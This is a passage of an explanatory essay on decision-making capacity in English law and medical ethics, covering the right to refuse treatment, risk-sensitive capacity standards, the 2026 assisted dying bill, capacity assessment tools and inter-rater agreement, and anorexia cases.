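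The weakness of this approach is that doctors' own values can affect what they put on the list. The court described what had happened to Jane Campbell, a severely disabled woman who caught pneumonia in 2003. Two consultants were inclined to think she would not want artificial respiration, until her husband showed them a photograph of her taking her degree. The right to refuse treatment does not help a patient whose doctors never offer it. *Taking account of the views of the patient* (2007), a law journal article, defends Munby J's judgment as an accurate and sensitive account of Burke's situation, and argues that some in the medical community misinterpreted it. The Court of Appeal's general rule still seems right, because otherwise a GP would have to prescribe antibiotics to anyone who demanded them for a cold. But patients like Campbell also need protection against doctors who underestimate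 how much these patients value their own lives.

### What others still owe

After finding that C could refuse dialysis, MacDonald said that her doctors could keep offering it and trying to persuade her. On 29 September she had refused treatment, then accepted it the same day after her father and a friend intervened and somebody spent an hour talking to her about her chances. A doctor who had just recorded that she had capacity and left would have failed her. But if doctors had pressured C until she gave in, her consent might have been no more valid than the refusal in *Re T*, which was ineffective because of a mother's pressure.

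*Common obstacles, challenges and barriers*, guidance from the NHS trust Mersey Care, says that when a patient makes a risky refusal, staff should consider whether more support, a better explanation or a different treatment could achieve the same result. They should also look out for pressure from other people. NICE, which publishes national guidance on health and social care, warns that the person someone picks to help them decide may be exerting undue influence. Staff who suspect this should take advice from a safeguarding lead.

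A refusal covers only what the person has refused. C could turn down dialysis and still have pain relief and nursing care. Mrs Hale can refuse the care home and accept a second stair rail. If she turns down the rail as well, someone can offer it again after her next fall. If her capacity changes, staff may have to assess it again. Baker J expected KK's capacity to decline as her illness progressed.

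## Should a riskier choice require more capacity?

Some ethicists think a patient should need more ability to refuse life-saving dialysis, as C did, than to choose between two painkillers. James Drane proposed this in 1984, and Buchanan and Brock took up the idea in *Deciding for Others* (1986). Their sliding scale requires better understanding and reasoning for choices with worse expected results.

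Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 publications that argued about whether riskier choices should require more capacity. They found 22 in favor of requiring more ability as risk rises, 12 in favor of requiring only stronger evidence of ability, and 7 in favor of neither.

Fogal and Schwan use two invented patients to show why the scale is attractive. Hansel and Gretel are both 40, with moderate paranoia and mania, and each has an infected toe that doctors want to amputate. Both refuse, partly because their paranoia makes them distrust the doctors. They understand and reason equally well. Without the amputation, Gretel will probably get another infection, which doctors can treat. Hansel also has diabetes and lung disease, so another infection would almost certainly kill him. Fogal and Schwan think the doctors should accept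 Gretel's refusal and override Hansel's. If both patients need the same level of ability, the doctors must accept both refusals or neither.

### What each mistake costs

An assessor can mistakenly let a patient who cannot decide come to harm, or mistakenly overrule a patient who can. The best argument for the sliding scale is that the first mistake gets worse as the danger rises, so assessors should be willing to wrongly overrule more patients to avoid it.

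To use invented numbers, suppose an assessor thinks there is an 80% chance that Mrs Hale can make a particular decision. If she can, overruling her does 10 points of harm and letting her choice stand does none. If she can't, letting it stand does 5 points of harm when she picks the weaker of two painkillers and 100 when she refuses a life-saving operation.

| | Weaker painkiller | Refusing the operation |
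|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of accepting her choice | 20% × 5 = 1 | 20% × 100 = 20 |
| Expected cost of overruling her | 80% × 10 = 8 | 80% × 10 = 8 |
| Cheaper course | Accept | Overrule |
| Chance of capacity needed to accept | 33% | 91% |

The last row comes from setting the two expected harms equal. If *H* is the harm from wrongly accepting a choice and *A* is the harm from wrongly overruling it, the assessor should accept the choice when the chance that the person has capacity is above *H* / (*H* + *A*).

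The table assumes that overruling Mrs Hale is equally bad in both cases, which is hard to believe, because operating on a woman against her will is much worse than giving her the wrong painkiller. If operating against her will counts as 50 points of harm, the assessor should accept her refusal, because overruling her now has an expected harm of 40 points, against 20 for accepting. If it counts as 200, the chance of capacity required to accept her refusal falls back to 33%, the same as for the painkiller.

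The argument therefore works only if the harm grows faster than the wrong of overruling someone. This is plausible when a short, simple treatment would save a patient's life, since a patient whom doctors wrongly overrule can still make other decisions later. It is much less plausible for someone like C, who feared years of dialysis. Berens and Kim found that publications appealing to this balance generally don't explain how to weigh the two.

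### Able to accept, unable to refuse

The philosopher Mark Wicclair published the best-known objection in 1991. Accepting a safe, life-saving operation carries little risk, while refusing it may be fatal. On a sliding scale, Mrs Hale could therefore have the capacity to accept the operation but not to refuse it, so her doctors would treat only "yes" as a valid answer.

Culver and Gert (1990) argued in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence* that competence applies to a kind of decision, whichever option the person chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* makes a related point with a cooking student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. The student is equally skilled whether a failure would spoil breakfast or lose them a place at chef school. It may be fair to demand more skill when more is at stake, but the reason would be protection, since the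 student's ability has not changed.

Defenders of the scale disagree about how to answer Wicclair. In 1986 Buchanan and Brock accepted that a patient might be competent to consent to a treatment but not to refuse it. In 1991 Brock added that consenting and refusing involve different reasoning, since they end in different choices. Ian Wilks also treated consenting and refusing as two decisions. This reply is weak, because a patient deciding about an operation has to compare having it with not having it, whichever she chooses. If Mrs Hale doesn't understand what would happen without the operation, she isn't in a good position to accept the operation either.

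Brudney and Siegler suggested in 2015 that the difference lies in when doctors should check capacity, because a dangerous refusal gives them more reason to consider it than agreement does. That is sensible, but it justifies only the decision to assess Mrs Hale, not the standard she then has to meet.

Den Hartogh's *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* (2015) gives a better answer. He agrees with Wicclair that a patient who cannot validly refuse a treatment cannot validly accept it, so if she changes her mind, doctors still need her legal representative's consent. But he thinks a choice that includes a deadly option may require more ability, whichever option the patient prefers. This view keeps the sliding scale, but it has the awkward implication that some patients who agree to life-saving treatment also lack capacity and go unnoticed because nobody checks them.

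Den Hartogh nevertheless agrees that the scale conceals paternalism. He would have doctors openly weigh the patient's abilities, the likely harm, how much the choice matters to the patient, and the wrong of overruling the patient. Fogal and Schwan reach a similar conclusion. They argue that Hansel's refusal is as much his own as Gretel's is hers, so a doctor who says that only Hansel lacks capacity is presenting a decision to protect him as a finding about his mind. They think the doctor is right to protect him but should be open about doing so.

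Part of this dispute is about what the word "capacity" means. In Berens and Kim's review, all 12 publications that treated a patient's abilities and right to decide as one question supported the sliding scale, while none of the 7 that treated them as separate questions did. For patients, the definition matters less than whether the reasons for overruling them are visible, because they can challenge a stated judgment about danger more easily than one hidden inside a finding of incapacity.

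### Ability, evidence and information

People who say that a riskier choice needs "more capacity" may mean that the person needs more ability. Mrs Hale would then have to understand and reason better to refuse the operation than to choose a painkiller.

They may instead mean that a riskier choice requires stronger evidence of capacity. Mrs Hale would need the same ability for both decisions, but the assessor would have to be surer that she had it for the riskier one, and might hold a second interview or ask for a specialist's opinion.

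Or they may mean that a riskier choice involves more information. An operation may have more possible results than a painkiller, and someone who can manage a few facts may struggle with a long list of them.

As stated, the calculation above supports demanding more evidence, because the 80% was the assessor's confidence in Mrs Hale. It would support demanding more ability only if we read the 20% as her own chance of choosing something that defeats her aims, which better reasoning would lower.

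The two views can lead to different decisions when the evidence is clear, although Wilks doubted that they differ in practice. Suppose an assessor has seen Mrs Hale five times and has no doubt that her understanding is modest but adequate for most decisions. Someone who requires only more evidence for riskier choices should let her refuse the operation, while someone who requires more ability may still overrule her. Berens and Kim found that critics of risk-sensitive standards always attacked the demand for more ability and never the demand for more evidence. The demand for more evidence is easier to defend because it requires more of the assessor without changing the standard for the patient.

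The amount of information a person must understand cannot justify a general sliding scale, because riskier choices are often no more complex than safer ones. Refusing a blood transfusion can be fatal but very simple to understand, while choosing between several drugs for a mild complaint can be confusing even when all of them are safe.

### English law since *Re T*

In *Re T*, Lord Donaldson said, "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." This most naturally means that a patient needs more ability to make a more serious decision, and for some years judges and commentators could cite it as English law.

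The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* does not require more capacity for a riskier choice. Under section 2(4), the standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, however dangerous the choice. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *A capacity masterclass from MacDonald J* lists as a settled principle, drawn from KK's case, that the threshold for capacity is "not an unduly high one". English courts also avoid Wicclair's problem because, as Berens and Kim note, they ask whether a person can make a decision about the treatment rather than testing consent and refusal separately.

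Risk still matters, because the relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of a decision. If Mrs Hale refuses the operation, she must be able to understand that she will probably die and use that fact in deciding. Choosing a painkiller involves no such fact. The test could therefore even give different results for Hansel and Gretel without a sliding scale. If Hansel's paranoia prevents him from believing that he may die, he may be unable to use the most important fact about his decision, while Gretel has no such fact to consider.

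Assessors can also take more care over a dangerous choice, by spending longer with the person or asking a colleague for a second opinion, but they must then apply the ordinary standard. This seems the best available compromise, although it will sometimes require doctors to accept a fatal refusal from a person who only just passes.

Fogal and Schwan cite a video experiment, published by Kim and colleagues in 2006, in which clinicians experienced in assessing capacity were "clearly influenced" by the risks and benefits facing the patient. An assessor influenced by risk might be demanding more ability or more evidence of it, or might simply dislike the choice.

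For *Difficult Capacity Cases*, Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 senior psychiatrists who assess patients in general hospitals in England, Scotland and New Zealand. Several said that they raise the threshold for capacity itself when the risk is higher, and one called this a "sliding scale". Interviews with a small group about their hardest cases cannot show how common the practice is, but any who do this in England are still applying Lord Donaldson's rule instead of the Act's.

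### Assisted dying

The Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill would have let terminally ill adults in England and Wales get help to end their lives if they had capacity under the Act. The day before MPs voted on it in September 2026, *Capacity, the 'support principle' and assisted dying* (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2026) pointed out that because the bill referred to the Act, the support principle would also have applied, so professionals would have had a duty to help people become able to decide to end their own lives.

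Supporters of the ordinary test can point out that patients already make fatal decisions under it. C could refuse dialysis without meeting a higher standard, so it may seem odd to require one from a dying woman who asks for lethal drugs. The duty to help also prevents unfair exclusion. Without it, a terminally ill man with a learning disability might fail the test only because nobody explained his options in words he could follow.

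The comparison with C isn't decisive, because C was refusing treatment and the woman is asking for help. The *Burke* case shows that a right to refuse treatment does not include a right to demand it. Parliament can attach conditions to help that it has no duty to allow, and this bill already excluded everyone who was not terminally ill.

The duty to help raises a more difficult problem. Mental Capacity Law and Policy warned that support to make the decision could become, even inadvertently, support for deciding to die. A man who depends on his carers might take their patient explanations to mean that they think he should go ahead. The presumption of capacity is also a worry, because if it applied in its usual form, a doctor who saw a 45% chance that a patient could not decide would have to treat the patient as able to, unless another of the bill's safeguards prevented it. With the values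 in the table, the doctor would need to be at least 91% sure that the patient could decide.

But wrongly turning a patient down harms them too. Someone with a few weeks to live may have no time for another assessment, and may die in the way they most feared. A future bill could keep the Act's test and the duty to help, but require positive proof of capacity from two specialists who had not helped the person prepare. This would demand more evidence without requiring dying people to reason better than everyone else. It would not eliminate the risk that help turns into encouragement.

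MPs had supported Kim Leadbeater's earlier version of the bill, but their majority fell from 55 at second reading to 23 at third, according to *Third Reading wrap-up* by Right To Life UK, which opposes assisted dying. That bill ran out of time in the House of Lords on 24 April 2026 (Wilkinson, 2026, *Assisted dying bill runs out of time in House of Lords*). Lauren Edwards introduced the new one on 17 June (Bone, 2026, *Assisted dying bill defeated in House of Commons*).

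On 11 September MPs rejected the assisted dying bill at second reading by 286 votes to 270. In *Assisted Dying Bill narrowly fails* (2026), Humanists UK called the result a dark day for democracy. A bill that loses this vote goes no further, so helping someone to end their life is still a crime in England and Wales as of December 2026. In *MPs vote against assisted suicide bill*, the religious newspaper Evangelicals Now thought another attempt unlikely for several years.

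## How do clinicians measure capacity, and how far do they agree?

An assessor can apply the Act's test in an ordinary conversation, with no set questions or scores. Researchers needed a method they could repeat across patients and hospitals, and many have used a model by two Americans, the psychologist Thomas Grisso and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum. It divides the capacity to decide about treatment into four abilities, which almost match the four in the Act.

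### The four-abilities model

| Ability | What the patient has to do | Nearest part of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Grasp the facts about the illness, the treatment, and its benefits and risks | Understand |
| Appreciation | Recognise that those facts apply to them | None of its own |
| Reasoning | Compare the options and their consequences | Use or weigh |
| Expressing a choice | State a clear and consistent decision | Communicate |

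The American list does not include retaining information, but interviewers partly test retention by asking patients to repeat what they have just heard.

The bigger difference is appreciation. A woman with psychosis may explain accurately what schizophrenia is and what the drugs for it do, and then insist that she doesn't have it. In the American model she understands but does not appreciate. An English assessor who thinks she lacks capacity has to say either that she cannot use the information or that she has not really understood it, since one of the relevant facts is that she is ill. In *Re C*, Thorpe J had considered whether C believed what his doctors told him, which is closer to appreciation than anything in the Act. (Whether assessors then penalise patients for having different values is a separate dispute.)

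### The MacArthur interview

Grisso and Appelbaum turned the model into a structured interview, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T). The review *Measures of healthcare decision-making ability in cognitive aging* (2025) found it in 22 articles, more than any other measure.

Before the interview, the assessor finds out the patient's diagnosis, symptoms and recommended treatment. The assessor then describes the illness, asks the patient to explain it back, and asks whether they have any reason to doubt the diagnosis. Next, the assessor describes the treatment and its benefits and risks, and the patient explains these back and says whether the treatment might help them. If an answer leaves something out, the assessor explains that part again. Finally, the patient chooses an option, gives reasons, and describes how each option would affect daily life. All this takes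 about 20 minutes.

Each item scores 0, 1 or 2. A patient can score up to 6 points for understanding, 4 for appreciation, 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice (Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues, 2026, *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients*).

Mr Doyle, an invented patient, is 74. Three heart tracings have shown an irregular rhythm that can lead to a stroke, and his doctor recommends a blood thinner.

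| Item | Mr Doyle's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the illness | "The heart goes out of time, you get a clot, and that's your stroke." | 2 |
| Understanding the treatment | "A tablet twice a day, for good." | 2 |
| Understanding benefits and risks | "Fewer strokes. There's some side effect." | 1 |
| Appreciating the illness | "Not me. They mixed up the tracings. It does flutter at night, mind." | 1 |
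| Appreciating the treatment | "No use to me. My heart's sound." | 0 |
| Reasoning about consequences | "My brother took it. He bruised, and he was always at the clinic." | 2 |
| Comparing the options | "If I leave it alone, I get no bruises and no clinic." | 2 |
| Effects on daily life | "I'd have to watch myself in the garden." | 1 |
| Consistency | His choice follows from his reasons. | 2 |
| Choice | "No tablets." | 2 |

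The patient scores 5 out of 6 for understanding, 1 out of 4 for appreciation, 7 out of 8 for reasoning and 2 out of 2 for expressing a choice. His reasoning works only if his heart is sound, and he may die if he is wrong about that. Adding up the scores would hide this problem, because the total of 15 out of 20 looks high.

The assessor should probably repeat the tracing while Mr Doyle watches, because hospitals sometimes mix up results. If he still denies the problem, an English assessor would have to decide whether he is unable to use the information and whether an impairment of the mind or brain is the cause. The MacCAT-T doesn't help with the second question because it covers only the four abilities, according to the review *Assessment of decisional capacity* (2025). It also records only what Mr Doyle says, and some people answer well and then act differently.

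### Why there is no pass mark

Grisso and Appelbaum (1995), in *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III*, explained that no score can settle whether someone has capacity, because the ability a person needs depends on the illness, the treatment, the likely consequences and other circumstances. Courts in different places also look at different abilities.

Researchers who set a cut-off anyway can get very different results from the same patients. In *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent*, a study of consent to research, 31 of 37 people with Alzheimer's disease (84%) failed on at least one ability when the researchers based the thresholds on healthy people's scores, but 23 (62%) failed when they used experts' judgments instead. Eight patients therefore had capacity by one method but not the other.

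The assessor also has to decide which facts to ask about, usually the two or three most important features, benefits and risks of the treatment. For *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR for monoclonal anti–beta‐amyloid antibodies*, Karneboge, von Boehn and Haberstroh (2025) asked 25 specialists to pick these for lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug that can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. In the first round, no risk on the list got votes from as many as half of them. They then saw one another's choices, and in a second round at least 80% of those who remained agreed on the same two risks. Severe bleeding in the brain, which affected 0.7% of patients on the drug and 0.1% on a placebo, was not listed as a separate item, so a patient could get full marks for understanding without mentioning it.

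This tailoring takes work, and few clinicians do it. Karneboge and colleagues cite a survey in which only 4% of psychiatrists used the MacCAT-T in practice.

### Quicker tools and memory tests

The Aid to Capacity Evaluation (ACE) is free and easier to use. The clinician asks about seven areas of the patient's actual decision, then rates the patient on a four-step scale from "definitely incapable" to "definitely capable". This rating is an overall verdict on capacity, which the MacCAT-T does not provide. Other tools do not use the patient's own decision. The Capacity to Consent to Treatment Instrument uses made-up stories about a brain tumour and blocked heart arteries. These make it easier to compare patients, but someone who reasons well about a fictional illness may not do so about their own.

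Sessums and colleagues (2011) covered 43 studies in their meta-analysis, *Does this patient have medical decision-making capacity?*, and judged the ACE the best available aid for physicians. They reported accuracy as likelihood ratios, the numbers by which test results multiply the odds that a patient lacks capacity.

About 26% of the medical inpatients in these studies lacked capacity. For a patient with that starting probability, a finding of incapacity on the ACE (likelihood ratio 8.5) raises the probability of incapacity to about 75%, and a finding of capacity (likelihood ratio 0.21) lowers it to about 7%.

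Doctors often have a score from a memory test already, such as the Mini-Mental State Examination, which has 30 points and covers memory, attention and knowing the date. The same calculation shows how far such a score can help:

| Score | Likelihood ratio | Chance of incapacity, starting from 26% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 6.3 | 69% |
| 20 to 24 | 0.87 | 23% |
| Above 24 | 0.14 | 5% |

A middling score hardly changes the odds that a patient lacks capacity. A low score is a good reason to assess the patient, but a ward that treated every score below 20 as proof of incapacity would be wrong about three in ten of those patients. It would be taking a status approach based on a score instead of a diagnosis. High scores can mislead too. Mr Doyle might score 29 out of 30 and still believe that the tracings belong to somebody else.

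### How many patients lack capacity?

The MacArthur study compared 75 people in hospital with schizophrenia, 92 with major depression and 82 with heart disease. Grisso and Appelbaum matched each patient with a healthy person for age, sex, race and social background. They used three long research instruments, from which they later developed the MacCAT-T. For understanding and reasoning, they set the "impaired" range so low that fewer than 5% of any healthy group fell into it.

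In the schizophrenia group, 28% did badly on understanding, 24% on reasoning and 23% on appreciation. Different patients failed different measures, so 52% did badly on at least one. The figure was 24% for depression, 12% for heart disease and 4% for the healthy volunteers, who skipped the appreciation measure because they had no illness to appreciate. A court that required only understanding would have passed 72% of the schizophrenia group, while one that required all three abilities would have passed 48%.

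These figures are strong evidence against presuming that psychiatric patients cannot decide. They probably underestimate impairment, because doctors kept the researchers away from some of the most disturbed patients. They also depend on how the researchers presented the information. The schizophrenia group's average score for understanding rose from 4.7 out of 10 after hearing all the information at once to 6.2 after hearing it again in short parts. This improvement is a good argument for the Act's support principle.

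Incapacity is common on ordinary medical wards as well. For *Prevalence of mental incapacity in medical inpatients and associated risk factors*, Raymont, Bingley and colleagues (2004) recruited 302 consecutive emergency admissions. They counted 72 as lacking capacity without an interview, because these patients were unconscious, severely cognitively impaired or unable to express a choice. Another 71 refused to take part or spoke no English. The researchers assessed the remaining 159 with the MacCAT-T and a clinical interview, and judged that 50 (31%) lacked capacity.

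They estimated that at least 40% of the whole sample lacked capacity. This is a minimum because they counted everyone who refused or spoke no English as having capacity. Excluding those 71 people would raise the figure to 53%.

The ward teams had noticed only 12 of the 50 patients who lacked capacity. They probably missed the others because a confused patient who agrees to antibiotics gives staff no obvious reason to question capacity, rather than through carelessness. Across the studies that Sessums and colleagues pooled, clinicians recognised 42% of such patients. They were usually right when they did report incapacity, so their main error was missing it.

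The Act does not seem to have changed this much. *Overestimating patients' capacity*, published after the Act came into force, reports that senior nurses thought 13% of hospital patients lacked the capacity for at least complex decisions. The paper interprets the gap between this figure and earlier research findings as a sign that staff still miss incapacity. That is plausible, but the nurses and the researchers judged different patients.

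Estimates also depend on who interviews the patients. In *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment*, another study of acute medical wards, psychiatrists found 14 of the 157 patients they could assess (9%) incapable, compared with 31% of those whom Raymont and colleagues interviewed. For psychiatric patients, the review *Mental capacity in psychiatric patients* (2007) found that a median of 29% lacked capacity, but its 37 papers had used 29 different tools. Hospital records give much higher figures. In *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients*, patients lacked capacity in 64% of the admissions that staff had assessed, but staff mostly assess people whose capacity they already doubt.

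### Do two assessors reach the same answer?

Marson and colleagues (1997), in *Consistency of physician judgments of capacity to consent in mild Alzheimer's disease*, showed five experienced physicians videotapes of the same interviews with 45 older people. The physicians did not know that 16 of these people were healthy and 29 had mild Alzheimer's disease. They reached 98% agreement on the healthy people but only 56% on the patients. All five heard the same questions and answers, so the disagreement must have come from how they judged what they heard. With 29 patients the exact percentage is uncertain, but agreement was poor for the people whose capacity doctors most often have to assess.

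Some of that 56% would have happened by luck. Researchers therefore use a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when assessors agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the patients with Alzheimer's disease, kappa was 0.14, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

A structured interview and more background information seem to improve agreement a good deal. In *Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric in-patients* (Cairns, Maddock and colleagues, 2005), two researchers separately interviewed 55 people recently admitted to a London psychiatric hospital, with one to seven days between the two interviews. Each researcher used the MacCAT-T and a clinical interview to decide whether the patient had capacity to make a treatment decision.

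The two assessors agreed on 91% of patients. One found that 43.6% lacked capacity and the other 45.5%, so they would have agreed on about 51% by chance (0.436 × 0.455 for incapacity plus 0.564 × 0.545 for capacity). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.91 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.82. That is very high, given that the assessors spoke to each patient separately and the patient's condition might have changed in between.

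Four senior clinicians then read transcripts of the interviews. When they had only the transcripts, the average kappa among them and the interviewer was 0.60. For a second set of transcripts, they also had short summaries of each patient's history and risk of harm, and kappa rose to 0.84. Cairns and colleagues think the extra information improved agreement, although practice may have helped too. Kappa between the interviewers and ward staff, who had not used the MacCAT-T, was only 0.51.

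When the panel discussed the cases that had divided them, they found they disagreed mostly about reasoning and appreciation. Some thought a glimpse of insight was enough to show appreciation, while others thought any significant wavering showed impairment. They would probably have disagreed about Mr Doyle's remark that his heart flutters at night. They also suspected they had been more inclined to find capacity in patients who agreed to treatment. After the discussion, they still disagreed about two cases.

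Some studies report even better agreement, but on how to score individual answers, which is easier than judging capacity. Bilanakis, Vratsista and colleagues (2013), in *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment*, found correlations of 0.93 to 1 between assessors' scores for individual items in 39 psychiatric inpatients. Assessors can agree that an answer deserves 1 out of 2 and still disagree about whether the patient should make the decision.

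The trial protocol *Project DECIDE II* (2025) describes a plan to record dementia care managers while they assess people's capacity to make an advance directive. Physicians or psychotherapists with expertise in capacity will then judge the same recordings. The results may show whether other professions can match these specialists.

### Agreement without a right answer

Judgments of capacity can't be checked against a later outcome, the way a blood test for diabetes can be checked against later damage to the eyes and kidneys. Cairns and colleagues say that they could not test whether their judgments were correct. When researchers report that a tool is accurate, they usually mean that it agrees with experts. The likelihood ratios for the ACE have the same limitation.

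Disagreement between assessors still puts a lower limit on their error rate. If two assessors watch the same interviews and apply the same legal standard but differ about 9 patients in 100, one of them must be wrong about each of the 9, so they average at least 4.5 errors each. Their agreement on the other 91 doesn't show that they are right about those patients, because both may have made the same mistake.

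The rise in agreement among the London panel illustrates the difficulty. The summaries may have helped the clinicians interpret what patients said. But the summaries also showed how dangerous each patient was, and if the clinicians all became stricter with dangerous patients, they would have agreed more without judging capacity any better.

Spencer, Wilson and colleagues (2017), in *Capacity in vacuo*, audited 72 assessments by a hospital psychiatry service. The odds of a finding of incapacity were about 22 times higher for patients who did not agree to the proposed intervention than for those who did. This might reflect bias against refusal, but it might also arise because the illnesses that take away capacity make people refuse, or because wards refer only the most worrying refusals. A high kappa between two assessors would not rule out bias, because assessors with the same bias would produce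 this pattern and still agree with each other.

Researchers can also check whether a tool separates groups that should score differently. Vossberg and colleagues compared 30 people with early Alzheimer's disease with 30 healthy people. After adjusting for age, sex and education, they found a significant difference only in understanding, where the patients averaged 5.1 out of 6 and the healthy group 5.5. The groups were small, and the adjustment had to correct for a large difference in education. Even a clear difference between the groups would not have shown which patients could make their own decision.

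A judge can legally settle whether a person has capacity, as Baker J did when he disagreed with all the professionals about KK. But he too had to rely on his own judgment of what she said.

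## Does "use or weigh" let the assessor's values in?

Parliament meant the Act's test to assess how people decide, not what they value. But the assessor must judge whether the person can use or weigh the relevant information, and cannot observe the weighing directly. The assessor knows only what the person heard, what they say about it and what they choose.

Banner (2012), in *Unreasonable reasons*, illustrates the difficulty with the example of a man at traffic lights. Somebody warns him that a lorry is speeding down the road and running the red lights. He understands the warning and steps out in front of the lorry. We know nothing about his reasoning, but most of us would say he failed to use the information, because he did not respond as he ought to have. We would also be assuming that he wanted to stay alive.

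Critics of the Act think assessors rely on such assumptions whenever they apply this part of the test. To find that someone cannot weigh a fact, an assessor has to judge that it affected the decision less than it should have, which requires a standard for how much it should count. If that standard comes from the person's own values, anyone who consistently prefers something deadly will pass the test. Under any other standard, the assessor is judging the person's values while claiming to judge only how the person made the decision.

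The judge in C's case accepted that she could give her prognosis no weight and still have capacity to refuse dialysis. Courts have found that women with anorexia who give no weight to the danger of starving lack capacity. If the test is neutral, assessors must be able to explain the difference without treating C's "sparkle" as more worth caring about than thinness.

### Needles and food

In *Re MB* (1997), a pregnant woman agreed to a caesarean section but could not bear the needle for the anaesthetic. The Court of Appeal held that irrationality does not take away a patient's capacity, even when the decision is "so outrageous in its defiance of logic" that no sensible person could have reached it. It then found that MB lacked capacity, because a fear like hers can "paralyse the will". Freyenhagen and O'Shea, in *Hidden Substance*, see this as part of a common pattern in which judges defend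 irrational choices in general and then find that the person in front of them lacks capacity.

However, *Re MB* is weak evidence that judges impose their own values. MB wanted the operation, so the court could compare her refusal with her own aims without deciding whether avoiding needles is a worthwhile goal. It still had to judge whether her fear had stopped her from deciding or was just another reason against the needle, which is a difficult question of degree.

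Anorexia is a harder case. In *A Local Authority v E* (2012), the Court of Protection held that a woman with severe anorexia could not decide about treatment because her "obsessive fear of weight gain" (quoted by Craigie and Davies in *Problems of Control*) overpowered all other thoughts. Even a patient's insight can count against her. Banner describes an older case, *B v Croydon Health Authority* (1995), in which a woman with a personality disorder refused to eat and explained her reasons clearly, but her "acute self-analysis" led a judge to doubt that she had made a true choice.

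The psychiatrist Jacinta Tan and her colleagues Tony Hope and Anne Stewart interviewed ten female patients with anorexia, aged 13 to 21, and eight sets of parents. They also gave the patients the MacCAT-T. The patients understood the risks, but death and disability mattered less to them than anorexia did. One patient, quoted by Freyenhagen and O'Shea, said, "I wasn't really bothered about dying, as long as I died thin." She also insisted that anorexia was part of her identity. Ten interviews are too few to show how many patients think like this, but they show that someone can know the facts and still value being thin more than staying alive.

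Structured interviews often miss this. *The ability to value* (2024) notes that patients with anorexia frequently pass the MacCAT-T while refusing to eat. In a study by Elzakkers and colleagues, cited in *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance*, clinicians judged that 46 of 70 women with anorexia had full capacity, and the MacCAT-T gave a similar figure, 43.

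Courts seem to be much stricter than clinics. Gough (2025), in *Affect, Autonomy, Authenticity, and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, reports Boyle's claim that no recorded case has found capacity in a person with anorexia who was refusing treatment. Courts see the patients who are closest to death, so we should expect courts to find incapacity more often than clinics do. But if Boyle is right that there are no exceptions, courts may in practice be taking a status approach to anorexia.

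Doctors' answers to a survey also suggest that values affect the result of a capacity assessment. In *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, Takimoto (2022) gave the same written case to physicians who treat eating disorders in three countries. In Britain, 32% of the 85 physicians thought that patients with anorexia lack the capacity to make appropriate decisions, compared with 35% in the United States and 23% in Japan. Across the survey, physicians who thought so put significantly more emphasis on "psychopathological values". The differences came from the physicians, since they had all read the same case.

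### Comparing the choice with the person's own values

An assessor can keep the test neutral by asking of every patient, as the court could for MB, whether the choice fits what the person already cares about. This works for many people with anorexia. *The ability to value* points out that many have conflicting values: they badly want to be thin but do not want to die. An assessor can ask such a patient how she plans to manage both, without deciding for her which matters more.

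Appealing to a conflict between a patient's values doesn't work when those values no longer conflict. Freyenhagen and O'Shea give the hypothetical example of Lucy, who has had anorexia for years and may soon die of it. She is usually lucid and passes cognitive tests. She doubts that her condition is as critical as the doctors say, and in any case she would rather die than gain weight. Thinness and control over her body have become part of who she is.

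Lucy's choice is consistent with her values, and it expresses a lasting identity. Some philosophers also require that a person would still accept a value after learning how they came to hold it. Lucy might meet this requirement too. If a therapist showed her that her drive to be thin was a reaction to overbearing parents, she might conclude that she had even more reason to keep control of her body.

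Freyenhagen and O'Shea infer that these neutral tests give the wrong answer. They acknowledge that this relies on the intuition that Lucy lacks capacity, which not everyone shares. According to Gough, the philosopher Jonathan Pugh leans towards accepting the refusal of a patient very like her. Accepting such refusals would keep the test neutral, but doctors would have to let some patients starve who might later have been glad of intervention.

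### Could she have decided otherwise?

Another solution, from the Act's Code of Practice, is to treat a person with anorexia as possibly unable to use information, because the compulsion not to eat may be too strong for them to ignore. The assessor then asks only whether the patient could have decided differently, and does not need to criticise thinness as a goal.

Freyenhagen and O'Shea test the idea that someone who cannot choose differently lacks capacity. One of their examples is Martin Luther, who supposedly told the assembly that wanted him to renounce his writings, "Here I stand; I can do no other." If he meant it literally, he could not have decided otherwise, yet few decisions seem more clearly a person's own. A gay man may likewise feel compelled to refuse a "cure" for being gay. So the inability to choose differently shows incapacity only if we can first tell a sick compulsion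 from a healthy conviction.

Gough tries to draw that line without judging what the person wants. He proposes a "non-tyranny" condition, under which someone can make a decision only if they can resist the influence of any single feeling, desire or value on it. A desire is tyrannical if nothing else the person cares about can change it, and if it also either directly drives them to act or changes their other beliefs and wishes to fit it. In advanced anorexia, a patient who has to face the conflict between living and losing weight often gives up her wish to live. Her values are then consistent, but only because her desire to lose weight has overridden the others.

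An assessor could investigate this in Lucy's case by finding out what she used to care about, and whether she dropped each of those things when it got in the way of losing weight. Gough contrasts the patient's inability to resist a value with his own veganism, which he refuses to resist. He never expects to eat meat, but he could do it out of politeness or for his health, and he would change his mind if someone proved that animals don't suffer.

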